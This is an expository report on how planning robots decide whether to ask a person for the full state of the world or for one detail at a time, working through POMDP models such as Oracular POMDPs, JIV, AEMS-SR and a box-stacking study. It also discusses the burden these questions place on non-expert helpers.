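# Robots that ask people for the full state of the world, and the burden this puts on non-experts

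## What a robot does not know and what it can ask a person

Robots that work among people often lack facts they need for their task, and someone nearby often knows them. Researchers who study planning under uncertainty have therefore made asking a person one of the actions a robot can choose, alongside driving, lifting or looking. Some of their methods let the robot ask only for a complete description of the current situation, while others let it ask about one detail at a time. The choice affects how hard the planning is and how much work falls on the person, who may have no training in robotics.

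In *Utilizing Human Feedback in POMDP Execution and Specification*, Hoelscher, Koert and colleagues studied a small task in which both kinds of question make sense. A robot arm has to build a tower out of paper boxes. Each box contains a coin that shifts its centre of mass, and the cameras that track the boxes cannot see where the coin is. A person can open the box and look. Without help, the robot can only set a box on the tower and watch whether it stays there. This is an *exploratory action*, a physical action that the robot takes partly to learn something. It does little harm close to the table, but in some versions of the task, a box that falls from above a fixed height ends the attempt.

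The robot's planner works with *states*. A state is a complete description of everything in the robot's model of its surroundings at one moment, written as a list of *properties* and their values. In the stacking task, a state gives the values of five properties for each box: its length, its height, the position of the hidden weight, its horizontal position and its height above the table. Since the robot cannot tell which state it is in, it keeps a *belief*, a set of probabilities over the possible states.

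### The planning model

The standard mathematical model of acting when the state is not fully known is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) set it out for artificial intelligence researchers, drawing on earlier work in operations research. Roboticists now use it for navigation, driving, grasping and work with people, as surveyed in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen, 2022). The model has seven parts.

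| Symbol | What it stands for | In the box task |
|---|---|---|
| S | the possible states | every combination of box positions and weight positions |
| A | the actions | put a box at a chosen place on top of the tower, move a box back, or ask where a box's weight is |
| Ω | the observations | how many boxes topple, or what the person answers |
| T(s, a, s′) | transition function: the probability that action a turns state s into state s′ | boxes stay or fall according to their centres of mass, and fallen boxes go back to the start |
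| O(s′, a, o) | observation function: the probability of observing o when action a has led to state s′ | the robot counts toppled boxes without error, and the person always answers correctly |
| R(s, a) | reward function: the immediate reward for action a in state s | 1 once the tower contains every box, 0 before that |
| b₀ | initial belief | every arrangement of the weights is equally likely |

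Solving a POMDP means finding a policy, a rule that picks an action for every belief, that maximizes the expected total reward. Most versions also discount later rewards, which favors policies that earn rewards sooner.

In the model, a question is an action like any other. Kaelbling and colleagues stress that every action can both change the world and bring information. Stopping to ask delays the robot, and a robot that drives forward may discover a dead end by crashing into it. Asking a person where a weight lies leaves the boxes as they are and produces a very informative observation.

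### How an answer changes a belief

After each action a and observation o, Bayes' rule turns the old belief b into a new one, b′:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ P(o, given b and a)

The sum gives the probability of each state s′ after the action, before the robot observes anything. The factor O then weights each probability by how likely the observation is in that state. Dividing by the overall probability of the observation makes the probabilities add up to 1.

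For example, a robot may have a box whose coin lies on either the left or the right, with a belief of 0.5 for each. The robot sets the box down with its right half over an edge, where it stays put with probability 0.9 if the coin is on the left and 0.3 if it is on the right. Setting the box down does not move the coin, so the sum leaves both probabilities at 0.5. If the box stays put, multiplying gives 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 for left and 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 for right. Dividing each by their total, 0.60, gives a new belief of 0.75 for left and 0.25 for right. If a second, independent trial has the same result, the belief becomes 0.9 and 0.1. More trials with the same result would bring the robot closer to certainty but never make it certain. A person who has looked inside and always tells the truth can make the robot certain in one step, because the observation function is then 1 for the true side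 and 0 for the other.

When there are several boxes, asking for the full state is different from asking about one box. A *full-state query* asks for the value of every property in the state. *Oracular Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Armstrong-Crews and Veloso, 2007) builds a planning model around this kind of query, in which an always-available oracle tells the robot its exact state for a fixed penalty. A *targeted query* asks about one property of one object. Hoelscher and colleagues let their robot choose which box to ask about.

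Suppose a robot faces three boxes, each with a coin that makes its left or right side heavier, and has no idea which side it is for any of them. There are eight possible states, each with probability 1/8. The full-state answer "left, right, left" puts all the probability on one state. If the robot asks only whether the second box is heavy on the right, a yes rules out four states and raises the other four to 1/4 each. Two more such answers, one for each remaining box, would identify the state. If the robot had known from the start that exactly one box was heavy on the right, that first yes would also have told it that the other two were heavy on the left.

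All of this assumes that the person is never wrong. If the person is right 80% of the time, the same yes rules out none of the states. Each of the four states that agree with it then has a probability of 0.2, and each of the other four has 0.05.

Each new property multiplies the number of states but adds only one question to the list. If each box has one coin, which can lie in any of three places, two boxes allow 9 arrangements, five allow 243 and ten allow 59,049, while the number of coin questions is only two, five and ten. Boutilier and Poole, in *Computing Optimal Policies for Partially Observable Decision Processes using Compact Representations*, give this exponential growth as one reason why even writing a problem down state by state is impractical. With the boxes' weights and positions also counted, the five-box stacking task has 933,120 states.

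That figure measures the planner's difficulty, not the length of the person's answer, since someone who describes a state gives one value per property without going through the other possible states. The planner's work also depends on how far ahead it looks. *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning* (Laouar, Ho and Sunberg, 2026) gives the number of different histories d steps ahead as (|A| × |O|)ᵈ, where |A| is the number of actions and |O| the number of observations, so ten actions and three observations already give 810,000 histories over four steps. Targeted queries increase |A| by one for every property the robot may ask about. A full-state query adds only one action but can increase |O|, because it can have as many different answers as there are states the robot has not yet ruled out.

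### What an answer is worth, and what it costs

The *value of information* of a question is how much better the robot expects to do if it learns the answer before acting, not counting any penalty for asking. Write V(b) for the expected reward of the best policy from belief b. The value of a question is the average of V over the beliefs its possible answers would produce, weighted by the probability of each answer, minus V(b). In a correct model this is never negative, because the robot can always ignore the answer. It can easily be zero, though. If a box will end up on the table wherever its coin is, learning the coin's location reduces the robot's uncertainty and changes nothing else. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, criticize the common practice of picking whichever question reduces uncertainty most,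 because that question can have no bearing on the task.

The *query cost* is the penalty that the designer assigns to a question to represent the person's time and effort. A robot should ask when the value of the information exceeds this cost. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) gives an example in which a simulated robot has failed at a task and can either make the repair that fits its guess about the cause or ask a person first. The penalty is 1 for the right repair, 10 more than that for a wrong one, and 3 for a question. A scripted stand-in for the person names the true cause 80% of the time, gives an unhelpful reply 15% of the time and names a wrong cause 5% of the time.

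If the robot's own guesses are right 40% of the time, acting at once costs 7.0 on average. An answer from a person lowers the expected cost of the repair to 2.4, a gain of 4.6. A question costs 3, so the robot should ask. If its guesses are right 80% of the time, an answer lowers the cost only from 3.0 to 1.8, a gain of 1.2, so the robot should not ask. The break-even accuracy is about 59%. It drops to 24% if a question costs 6, and at a cost of 10 the robot should never ask. Pathak and Krishna also gave this choice to off-the-shelf vision-language models, which did not adjust how often they asked when the cost of a question changed fourfold.

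So the result depends heavily on the penalty chosen for asking a person, and designers choose it in different ways. Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey (2011), in *Learning Accuracy and Availability of Humans Who Help Mobile Robots*, base the penalty on answering time and interruption, assume the planner knows it in advance for each person, and apply none if nobody responds. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let the user set separate penalties for reading a question and writing an answer. *HARPS* (2021), a system in which a robot searches for a target with help from a person watching camera feeds, applies a slight penalty to each query. In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), the penalty is highest immediately after a question and then falls steadily to a minimum, which discourages the robot from asking twice in a row. If the penalty is too low, the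 plan that scores as optimal will have the robot pester people.

A robot can also use this figure to choose between the two kinds of question. A correct full-state answer contains the answer to every targeted query, so its value of information can never be lower. If both kinds of question put the same burden on the person, a robot would lose nothing by always asking for the full state. Targeted queries are therefore better only if the full-state query is a greater burden or the person can't answer it.

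### Questions of fact, of preference and of action

A robot that asks where the coin is wants a fact about its surroundings. Robots also ask what people want and what the robot should do, but studies of those questions give only indirect evidence about the burden of describing a state.

A robot can ask about a person's preferences. In *Here's What I've Learned* (2021), the robot shows a person several possible motions, such as carrying dishes at different heights, and the person picks the one closest to what they want. Hoelscher and colleagues separate preferences from factual questions. Before planning starts, users state their preferences by choosing logical sentences on a screen, for example that at least one blue box must sit above height 3. During the task, the robot asks only about the boxes' weights.

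Questions of action require a person to decide what the robot should do. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026), a robot exploring tunnel-like spaces can call on a remote operator when it gets stuck. The operator replies by placing a waypoint, a spot on the map for the robot to head for. Jiang and colleagues note that novices may understand too little about the robot's internal state or abilities to guide it well. Rosenthal and colleagues avoid this difficulty by having their robot ask people in nearby offices where it is, but not which way to go.

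These distinctions are not built into the mathematics. Boutilier and Poole describe a robot that fetches coffee, and in their model "the user wants coffee" is a property of the state, just like "it is raining". A quick check returns yes with probability 0.8 if the user wants coffee and 0.1 if not, and the robot applies Bayes' rule to the reply as it would to any other observation. The questions differ in what a person must know to answer them well. Anyone who opens the box can report on the coin, only the user can settle what the user wants, and advising the robot on what to do next requires some understanding of what it can do.

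This report examines a claim about questions of fact. Hoelscher and colleagues write that complete state information can be cumbersome, or even infeasible, for users to provide. They use this to motivate targeted queries, and leave studies with non-experts to future work. The burden in their own task depends on how literally one takes "complete". Five boxes with five properties each make 25 values, which would be tedious to recite. But the robot knows 20 of them at the start, so a person who filled in only the missing ones would give five coin positions.

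In other tasks, the state has very few variables. In the navigation problem of Rosenthal and colleagues, the only variable is the robot's location, so the full-state query is "Where am I?" This is as narrow as any targeted query, and a person in a nearby office can answer it in a few words.

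## Asking for the whole state: the oracle models

A robot that can only ask "what is the state?" has to decide before each action whether to ask or to act on its current belief. *Approximation Algorithms for Solving Cost Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Bayer, 1999) describes an early version of this decision. Its model separates world actions, which change the surroundings but return no information, from observation actions, which only return information. An agent can have many observation actions to choose from, as a doctor does with tests. Performing all of them would reveal the entire state but incur a large penalty.

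Bayer noted that the approximate planners of the time chose actions for an agent that was already "lost" but did nothing to keep it from getting lost. Bayer's method first solves the problem as if the agent could always see the state, then adds the costs of observing to the rewards and solves the changed problem, repeating this if necessary. Actions that make a later observation necessary now carry its cost, so the agent can prefer a route on which it will not lose track of the state. Bayer was still comparing the method with exact solutions when the paper appeared.

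### The Oracular POMDP

In 2007, Armstrong-Crews and Veloso reduced the robot's observation actions to one, a query for the full state. In their Oracular POMDP, the robot receives no ordinary observations. At each time step, it either takes a task action or consults an oracle at a fixed cost λ. The oracle can be a person or a highly accurate sensor.

Between questions, the robot observes nothing, so only the transition function changes its belief. Suppose a robot knows which square of a corridor it is in, and each step forward succeeds with probability 0.9. The probability that it is where it intended to be is 0.9 after one step, 0.81 after two and 0.73 after three. The answer to a question makes the robot certain of its location again, until it takes another step.

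A robot that always knew the state would face an ordinary Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP is much easier to solve than a POMDP, because the planner needs values only for the states and not for every possible belief. Armstrong-Crews and Veloso use the MDP solution as a shortcut in their algorithm, J-MDP Information Value (JIV). Leaving out discounting, the rule works like this:

1. Solve the MDP. This gives Q(s, a), the expected total reward if the robot takes action a in state s and knows the state at every step from then on.
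2. Find the best task action under the current belief. Average Q(s, a) over the belief for each action and take the highest average, maxₐ Σₛ b(s) Q(s, a).
3. Find the value of asking. The robot would pay λ, learn the state and take the best action for that state, which is worth Σₛ b(s) maxₐ Q(s, a) − λ on average.
4. Ask if step 3 gives the higher number, and otherwise take the action from step 2. Then update the belief and return to step 2.

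As Rosenthal and colleagues describe it, the robot asks for help only when asking costs less than acting under uncertainty. The MDP has to be solved only once, before the robot starts, and each later decision requires computing a few averages. Armstrong-Crews and Veloso found that their algorithm did far better than an earlier approximate method on a new test problem with hundreds of thousands of action-state combinations.

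### A robot with two possible locations

A small navigation problem from Rosenthal and colleagues illustrates the rule. They use it to study people who may be absent or mistaken, but the arithmetic is simplest if the person always answers correctly.

The robot starts at location 1 and makes two moves, each of which can be B or C. If it starts with B, it reaches location 2 with probability 0.75 and location 3 with probability 0.25. Starting with C reverses these probabilities. At location 2, C earns 10 and B loses 10. At location 3, B earns 10 and C loses 10. Before its second move, the robot can ask where it is, which subtracts 1 from its total.

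Suppose the robot has started with B, so its belief is 0.75 for location 2 and 0.25 for location 3. If it acts at once, its best move is C, which earns 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 10 = 5 on average. If it asks, it always makes the right move and earns 10 − 1 = 9, where 1 is the penalty for asking. Before the penalty, asking earns 5 more on average than acting at once, so asking is better whenever the penalty is less than 5.

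The same calculation works for other beliefs. If p is the probability of the likelier location, acting at once has an expected reward of 20p − 10, and getting the answer first raises it by 20(1 − p). If asking subtracts 1 from the reward, the robot should ask unless it is more than 95% sure of the location.

JIV makes the best possible choice here because the second move ends the task. The values from step 1 assume that the robot will know the state at every later step without asking, but this problem has no later steps.

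### Why the rule is rarely optimal, and what looking ahead adds

Most tasks last longer. In *An approximate algorithm for solving oracular POMDPs*, Armstrong-Crews and Veloso (2008) acknowledge that JIV, though efficient, will rarely find the optimal solution. The values it uses leave out the penalties the robot will incur later to keep track of the state.

The error becomes visible if the robot in the two-location problem can also wait where it is, at a cost of 0.1. The robot learns nothing by waiting, since an Oracular POMDP has no ordinary observations. But the MDP solution assumes the robot will know its location from the next step on, so it values waiting at 10 − 0.1 = 9.9, while asking is worth 9 and moving at once is worth 5. The robot therefore waits, faces the same choice again, and keeps waiting forever, when the best plan is to ask immediately.

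In their 2008 paper, Armstrong-Crews and Veloso add lookahead to the rule to make LAJIV. The planner considers several steps of possible actions and questions before it uses the known-state values. In the waiting example, a plan to wait ten times and then know the location without asking appears to be worth 10 − 1 = 9, the same as asking now. With eleven steps of lookahead, waiting eleven times is worth only 8.9, so the robot asks. If the penalty for each wait were 0.01 instead of 0.1, the planner would need to look 101 steps ahead.

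With enough lookahead, Armstrong-Crews and Veloso's planner can bring the expected reward arbitrarily close to optimal, but each extra step adds computing time. The planner can start with a shallow search and deepen it until the robot has to act, so the robot always has a plan ready, and a better one if there is more time.

A robot that ignores the cost of later questions can also choose the wrong first action, even when it knows exactly where it is. *Online Planning in POMDPs with State-Requests* (Avalos, Bargiacchi and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example with two possible first actions. Action 1 is the better start both for an agent that always knows the state, which earns 10, and for an agent that can never ask, which earns 5. An agent that can ask at cost c has to ask twice after action 1 to earn the full 10, so action 1 is worth 10 − 2c, or 5 if it never asks. After action 2 it asks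 only once and earns 9 − c. Action 2 is therefore the better start whenever a question costs between 1 and 4. At a cost of 2, for example, action 1 is worth 6 and action 2 is worth 7. Bayer had this kind of case in mind, where a robot should avoid getting lost because finding out where it is costs too much.

### A request before every action

Avalos and colleagues call their model a POMDP with State Requests. Unlike the Oracular POMDP, it keeps ordinary observations, so a robot can navigate with a cheap, imprecise sensor and request the exact state only when it needs it. Before every action, the robot decides whether to request the state. If it does, it incurs a penalty c, learns the state immediately and then chooses its action.

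Avalos and colleagues show how to translate their model into a standard POMDP by splitting each time step into two halves, one for the request and one for the action. Each half has a discount factor of √γ, where γ is the original factor, so the two together discount by γ as before. They split the step because adding the request to the robot's list of actions would make asking take a whole time step, and the extra discounting would reduce the value of all later rewards.

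Standard planners can solve the translated problem in principle, but its size makes this difficult. Many planners build a search tree that starts from the current belief. Expanding a node adds one new node for each combination of an action and an observation that could follow, or |A| × |Ω| nodes. If the robot may request the state before acting, the planner must repeat this expansion for each possible answer, as well as for the case where the robot doesn't ask. With k possible states, one expansion therefore adds (1 + k) × |A| × |Ω| nodes.

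RobotDelivery, a test problem that Avalos and colleagues designed, has four actions and five observations. In its largest version, the robot starts at a known position and a package is waiting at the end of one of seven corridors, so there are seven possible states. A planner without requests would add 4 × 5 = 20 nodes in the first expansion, while one with requests adds 8 × 20 = 160. The tree grows by a similar factor at every level, and the number of possible states can rise as the robot moves, because some moves fail.

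Much of this tree is repetition. Once a robot has learned that it is in state s, its prospects no longer depend on its earlier actions and observations. Avalos and colleagues therefore keep a single node for each known state and connect every request that could produce that answer to it. The tree becomes a graph, and the planner works out what follows from each known state only once. They do not merge nodes in which the robot is still unsure of its state, because checking every new belief against all the earlier ones would take too long.

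Their planner, AEMS-SR, adapts a method called Anytime Error Minimization Search (AEMS). For every node, it keeps an upper and a lower bound on the reward the robot can expect from there. It expands the node that seems to contribute most to the uncertainty about the current decision. It estimates this contribution from the gap between the node's bounds and how likely the robot is to reach the node, with later visits discounted. Infinitely many paths can lead to a node in the graph, rather than just one as in a tree, because a robot can request the state, move around and later return to the same state. AEMS-SR adds up all these paths by solving a set of linear equations over the known-state nodes. Given enough time, it comes within any chosen distance of the optimal reward.

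Some existing methods for computing upper bounds also fail when the agent can make requests. Avalos and colleagues give an example in which the state jumps at random between two values at every step, and the agent gains 1 if its action matches the state and loses 1 if it does not. Without requests, an agent that knows the current state gains 1 now and an average of 0 after that, so the Fast Informed Bound, a standard method, gives an upper bound of 1. But if each request subtracts 0.1 from the reward, an agent that requests the state at every step gains 0.9 per step, or 90 in total with a discount factor of 0.99. Avalos and colleagues correct the bound by including the request in its calculation.

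### Results on RobotDelivery and Tag

In RobotDelivery, the robot receives a reward of 1 for each package it carries to the delivery point. An episode has three packages on average. The robot senses only how many walls surround it, and gets a signal when it reaches a package or makes a delivery. Each request for the full state subtracts 0.1 from the reward. A new package sometimes sits in a waiting area before it moves to a corridor, so a robot that asks too early has to ask again. The versions with three, five and seven corridors have 133, 305 and 541 states.

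In Tag, the robot chases a target that moves away from it. The robot sees the target only when both are on the same square. It loses 1 point for each move or request, gains 10 for catching the target, and loses 10 for a failed attempt.

Avalos and colleagues compared AEMS-SR with the original AEMS and with POMCP, a widely used planner that estimates the value of actions by simulating many possible futures. These are the average returns with one second of planning per action:

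| Planner | 3 corridors | 5 corridors | 7 corridors | Tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POMCP | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.93 | −17.47 |
| AEMS | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.94 | −5.35 |
| AEMS-SR | 2.50 | 1.45 | 0.94 | −4.50 |
| AEMS-SR, updating its bounds as it goes | 2.03 | 2.21 | 2.16 | −4.53 |

A return just below 1 in RobotDelivery means that the robot left the room immediately, without asking anything or delivering a package. This happened with POMCP and AEMS in all three versions. AEMS-SR had time for far more search, with about 20,000 expansions per decision in the three-corridor version, compared with 152 for AEMS. In the seven-corridor version, it made about 8,000, compared with 51 for AEMS, but that was not enough, and the robot still left immediately.

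Since each known state has one node, the planner can save an improved bound for it and reuse that bound later in the task. This raised the return with seven corridors from 0.94 to 2.16. With three corridors it lowered the return from 2.50 to 2.03, and giving this version of the planner more time also lowered its return slightly, from 2.33 at a tenth of a second to 2.03 at a full second. Avalos and colleagues caution that tighter bounds do not necessarily bring higher returns.

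All the planners in the comparison could request the state, so comparing them shows how well each planned with requests but gives little indication of how much the requests helped. The simulator supplied every answer, and each request carried a penalty equal to a tenth of the reward for a delivery, or to the penalty for a single move in Tag. The comparison did not test whether a person could answer with so little effort.

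Avalos and colleagues left out many existing test problems because one request for the full state makes them trivial. If the hidden facts never change, the robot only needs to ask once. In the box-stacking task of Hoelscher and colleagues, for example, the coins stay where they are inside the boxes and the robot can see everything else, so a correct full-state answer at the start would remove all uncertainty for the whole task. The elaborate planning of AEMS-SR is useful when the surroundings keep changing or the robot keeps losing its place, and then a person may have to describe the state many times.

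### Learning, delayed harm and other variants

Reisinger and Tam (2023), in *Markov decision processes with observation costs*, list work on the same choice in environmental management, communications and medical treatment, where it is called "optimal inspections" or "costly observations". In their own model, a controller that does not observe the state has to repeat its previous action. Its belief then depends only on the last state it saw, the action it chose and the number of steps since. At each step, the planner compares continuing for one more step with observing the state, at a constant cost, and choosing a new action. This keeps the calculation small. The model suits a treatment that changes only at check-ups better than a robot that has to steer between questions.

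The planners described so far know in advance how likely each action is to lead to each state. *Reinforcement Learning with State Observation Costs* (Nam, Fleming and Brunskill, 2021) drops this assumption. Its agent has to learn the effects of its actions, and at each step it can either observe the full state, which lowers its reward, or act without any observation. One of the paper's algorithms observes the state at every step for a fixed number of episodes, estimates the transition probabilities from those observations, and only then plans when to observe. Exact observations make this learning much easier because the agent can count how often each action led from one state to another. Nam and colleagues have laboratory tests and phone sensors in mind as the source of these observations. A person in the same role would have to describe the full state at every step until the learning phase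 was over.

*Reinforcement Learning with Action-Triggered Observations* (2025) generalizes the model of Nam and colleagues by giving each action its own probability of revealing the state. Their model is the special case in which every action has two versions, one that always reveals the state and one that never does, and the reward includes the observation cost.

A change that matters more for people is in how the model penalizes asking. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) considers a phone app that encourages physical activity. The app can see some facts about the user directly, but has to send a survey to learn how committed the user currently is to being active. An answer reveals this hidden part of the state exactly. Asking affects the transition function rather than incurring an immediate penalty, so it can make the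 user's later states worse, for example because frequent surveys wear people down until they stop engaging with the app.

If every question carries the same fixed penalty, the tenth in an hour counts as much as the first, and answering it doesn't change the robot's surroundings. In the model of Gao and colleagues, a question can use up goodwill that the system needs later, so the planner has to weigh that loss too. They also explain that a system that asks about a changing state may have to keep asking indefinitely, even after it has learned perfectly how the world works, because chance events continue to alter the state. By contrast, an agent that asks only to learn how rewarding its actions are needs to ask less and less as its estimates improve.

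### What makes the question attractive, and what it assumes

The full-state query adds only one action to the planner's list, and its answer removes all uncertainty about the current state, so the planner can ignore everything that happened before. The planner can then use values from the much easier MDP, as JIV does, or share one node among many branches, as AEMS-SR does. Most of these advantages require a complete answer, because after a partial answer the robot's belief still depends on what it has already seen and done.

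A fixed penalty for each query is reasonable when the robot is using a sensor. Avalos and colleagues give the example of a battery-powered robot with an accurate sensor that uses a lot of electricity, and switching on such a sensor may take the same energy whatever it detects. A person's effort, however, depends on how much they have to report. Nam and colleagues let the penalty vary with the state and the action, and Rosenthal and colleagues set it separately for each person, but neither model ties it to the number of values the person has to supply.

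A designer can partly make up for this by setting a higher penalty for asking in tasks with larger states. Suppose that reporting the position of one coin in the box task takes a person one unit of effort, so the designer sets the penalty for a full-state query at 5. This is about right at the start, when the robot knows nothing about the five coins. If the robot later works out the positions of four coins by watching which boxes topple, the person needs to report only one, but the penalty is still 5. The robot may then not ask even when a short answer would be worth having. A penalty of 1 would make the robot ask too readily at the start.

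The models also assume that the answerer knows the whole state. This is plausible in Gao and colleagues' app, since users know their own commitment best. In RobotDelivery, the answerer would need to know both which square the robot is on and where the package is. Someone watching the whole room could report this, but someone standing in one corridor might not be able to. In the box task, nobody knows where the coins are until they look, so a person would have to open all five boxes to give a complete answer. As Rosenthal and colleagues point out, real people are also not always available or accurate.

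*Ask When It Pays* (2026) describes a navigation system that deliberately restricts its oracle. An agent searching for a particular object chooses among four types of question, each with its own fixed penalty. For example, it can ask for a rough hint about where to go, or ask whether it has found the right object. The oracle is a program with access to information about the target and its surroundings, but it may give only the kind of answer the question calls for. It never gives the planner map coordinates, path lengths or a sequence of moves, so that its hints resemble the directions a person might give.

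## Asking about one property: targeted queries

Hoelscher and colleagues (2018) allow targeted queries by adding a separate action to the planner's list for each fact the robot may ask about. In the stacking task, this means one possible question for each box.

*Interactive Planning under Uncertainty* (Hölscher, 2017), a master's thesis by the paper's first author, describes an earlier version of the system. When the robot asks a question, its arm points at the box and a screen shows a picture of the box with a button at each place the weight could be. The person answers by clicking a button, and may have to open the box first, but does not need to know how the robot represents the task.

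Hölscher argues that most people would not want to describe the whole state to a robot repeatedly. A robot can also measure some properties, such as its own position, more precisely than a person can report them. A robot that sorts books can see a book's colour with a camera, so it never needs to ask about that. It can find out the author only by asking. It can learn the book's size either by asking or by trying to fit the book on a shelf, so it has to choose between the two. The robot faces the same choice with the hidden weights in the stacking task.

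### Planning with many possible questions

According to Hoelscher and colleagues, adding targeted queries to a POMDP is fairly simple, but finding a good policy afterwards is hard because there are so many actions. A formula in the survey by Lauri and colleagues shows how quickly the difficulty can grow. An exact planner works backwards from the end of the task and builds conditional plans, each made up of a first action and a further plan for every observation that could follow. If there are N plans for the remaining steps, there can be up to |A| × N^|Ω| plans that start one step earlier, where |A| is the number of actions and |Ω| is the number of possible observations.

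With ten actions and three observations, there are 10 possible plans for the last step, 10,000 for the last two and 10 trillion for the last three. Adding five questions raises these numbers to 15, about 50,000 and about 1.9 quadrillion, so the planner may have to consider almost 200 times as many three-step plans. It can discard plans that are never the best choice, but exact methods are still suitable only for problems with up to a few dozen states.

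Hoelscher and colleagues avoid this growth by fixing the size of the policy in advance. They store it as a graph, an approach that goes back to *Periodic Finite State Controllers for Efficient POMDP and DEC-POMDP Planning* (Pajarinen and Peltonen, 2011). The graph has one layer for each time step, and each layer has a set number of nodes. Each node contains one action and, for each possible observation, an arrow to a node in the next layer. The robot performs the action, observes the result and follows the matching arrow. For the stacking task, the graph has 15 layers of 15 nodes, or 225 nodes, however many questions the robot can choose from.

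The planner starts with a random policy and improves it by alternating between two passes:

1. **Forward pass.** The planner draws a set of *particles* from the initial belief. Each particle is one possible state, with a particular arrangement of the weights. The planner simulates the current policy on every particle and records which ones arrive at each node. The particles at a node approximate the belief the robot would have there, so the planner does not have to go through all 933,120 states.
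2. **Backward pass.** Starting from the last layer, the planner tries every action on the particles at each node. For each observation that results, it finds the node in the next layer from which those particles do best. It then keeps the action with the best average result.

Suppose half the particles at a node have the second box's weight on the left and half have it on the right. When the planner tries the action "ask about the second box", the answer separates the two halves. The planner can then send each half to its own node and place the box there to suit the weight's position. It compares the average result with that of every stacking action and keeps the best action.

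Each extra question gives the planner one more action to try at every node, but the graph stays the same size. If the robot has 15 stacking actions, adding five questions makes the backward pass about a third longer, far less than the 200-fold increase in the exact planner's example. Hoelscher and colleagues found that targeted queries did not make planning significantly harder. Planning without questions took 40 seconds on average for five boxes.

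Pajarinen (2020) explains in *Technical Report* that the fixed size also means the time for each round of improvement is known in advance, and that the policy improves steadily from round to round. The disadvantage, Lauri and colleagues point out, is that when a method searches only a restricted set of policies, it is often impossible to tell how far the result is from the best possible one. In the stacking task, repeated runs at least produced almost identical policies.

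### Five boxes and three conditions

Hoelscher and colleagues tested the method in simulation with five boxes. One short box stood in the middle of the building area as the foundation. They varied the maximum height from which a box could fall without ending the attempt.

To check whether the task required the robot to gather information at all, they first compared their planner with QMDP when the robot had no person to ask. QMDP relies on the same known-state values as JIV, so it never has the robot act just to learn. With QMDP, the robot needed more actions to finish the tower, and its success rate dropped when the height limit was 1, meaning boxes could fall only from the level directly above the foundation.

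The main comparison was between a robot that could not ask anything, one that could use the full-state query of Armstrong-Crews and Veloso, and one that could use targeted queries. Both kinds of question increased the success rate significantly, especially when the height limit was low. The full-state query always required the person to report on every box, while the robot with targeted queries asked fewer questions when the height limit let boxes fall from higher up. But it carried out slightly more actions than the robot with the full-state query, because it discovered some of the weights by stacking.

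The size of the saving depends on what one counts. Hoelscher and colleagues count a full-state answer as one query per box, which is a reasonable measure of how much the person has to find out and report. But one full-state answer is enough for the whole task, so the full-state query interrupts the person less often whenever the other robot asks more than one targeted question.

### Why the robot asks more when a fall is costly

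Hölscher's thesis explains when a question is better than an experiment. It compares a robot that cannot ask with one that can ask up to five questions per attempt. The thesis calls them "oracle questions", but each is about the weight in a single box, so they count as targeted queries here.

Suppose a box has two equally likely weight positions. The robot needs one action to put the box in its final place, and finding out where the weight is may take extra actions:

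| Height limit | Average extra actions if the robot tries the box | Extra actions if the robot asks |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1 |

If the limit is high, the robot can try the box on top of the tower. Half the time the box stays there, and the robot needs no extra action. Otherwise it falls, and the robot needs one extra action to place it correctly. Asking always takes one extra action, so trying is better.

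If the limit is 1, the robot has to test boxes on the foundation before it starts to build. A test takes one action if the box falls and two if it stays, because the robot then has to remove the box to make room for the next test. The average is 1.5 actions, so asking is better.

Even with a high limit, the robot may ask when the tower is already tall and it has little information about the remaining boxes, since one mistake could knock down much of the tower. For example, suppose a wrong guess would also knock down two boxes already stacked. Replacing all three would take three actions, so trying would add 1.5 actions on average, and asking would again be better.

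Questions also become more useful when a weight has more possible positions. The robot observes only how many boxes fall, not which way they tip, so with five possible positions it may need five attempts to find the right one, while a question still takes one action.

With a height limit of 1, the robot never used more than two questions, even when the user allowed more. Other tests in the thesis suggest why. The foundation box never moves, so its weight does not matter. Hölscher found, in a version without a height limit, that learning the last weight did not help once the robot knew all the others. The robot can put the last box directly above the one below it, and its weight is not enough to tip the tower. This leaves three boxes whose weights matter, and the robot can test one of them on the foundation, so two questions may be enough. A full-state answer would give all five weight positions,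 including at least two that the robot does not need.

### When the saving shrinks

Targeted queries spare the person from reporting facts that are irrelevant or that the robot can easily discover. They save the most effort when most of the hidden facts are of this kind. In one of Hölscher's tests, the boxes had different lengths and the longest was the foundation. The robot stacked them in order of length, so each box rested entirely on a longer one and the tower would stand whatever the boxes weighed. Asking for one weight or for the full state would not have helped.

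The saving shrinks as more properties matter and experiments become riskier. Questions help more at low height limits, and Hoelscher and colleagues suggest this is because the robot must determine each box's centre of mass before the real stacking can start. If the limit is 0, any fall ends the attempt, so the robot cannot safely test a box and can learn about the weights only by asking.

In the extreme case, every hidden property matters and the robot can discover none of them itself. A full-state query could then be less of a burden than targeted queries, provided it covers only what the robot does not know. With ten such properties, the person reports ten values either way, but targeted queries may interrupt them ten times instead of once. Sorting by author would create this problem in the book example. Hölscher recommends leaving properties that only a person can supply out of the model,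 because they could lead to many questions.

Familiar objects, by contrast, reduce the number of questions the robot needs to ask. Hölscher's system reuses what it has learned about the weights for the next tower. If a new box joins nine familiar ones, the robot needs at most one targeted query to learn its weight, while a literal full-state query would cover all ten boxes again.

### A limit on questions instead of a penalty

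In most of the oracle models, the designer sets a penalty for each question. Hölscher instead lets the user choose how many questions the robot may ask during an attempt. The planner's state includes the number of questions left, and once that number reaches zero, the robot gets no more answers. A user who does not want to be disturbed can set the limit to zero. A non-expert can understand a limit of three questions more easily than a penalty weighed against the reward for a finished tower.

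In this system, each question takes one time step, and a discount factor of 0.9 reduces the value of the finished tower by 10% for every step of delay. Moving a box causes the same delay, so the planner penalizes a question no more than a robot action. Until the robot reaches the limit, it will ask whenever this saves time on average, even if the person would rather let it try the box.

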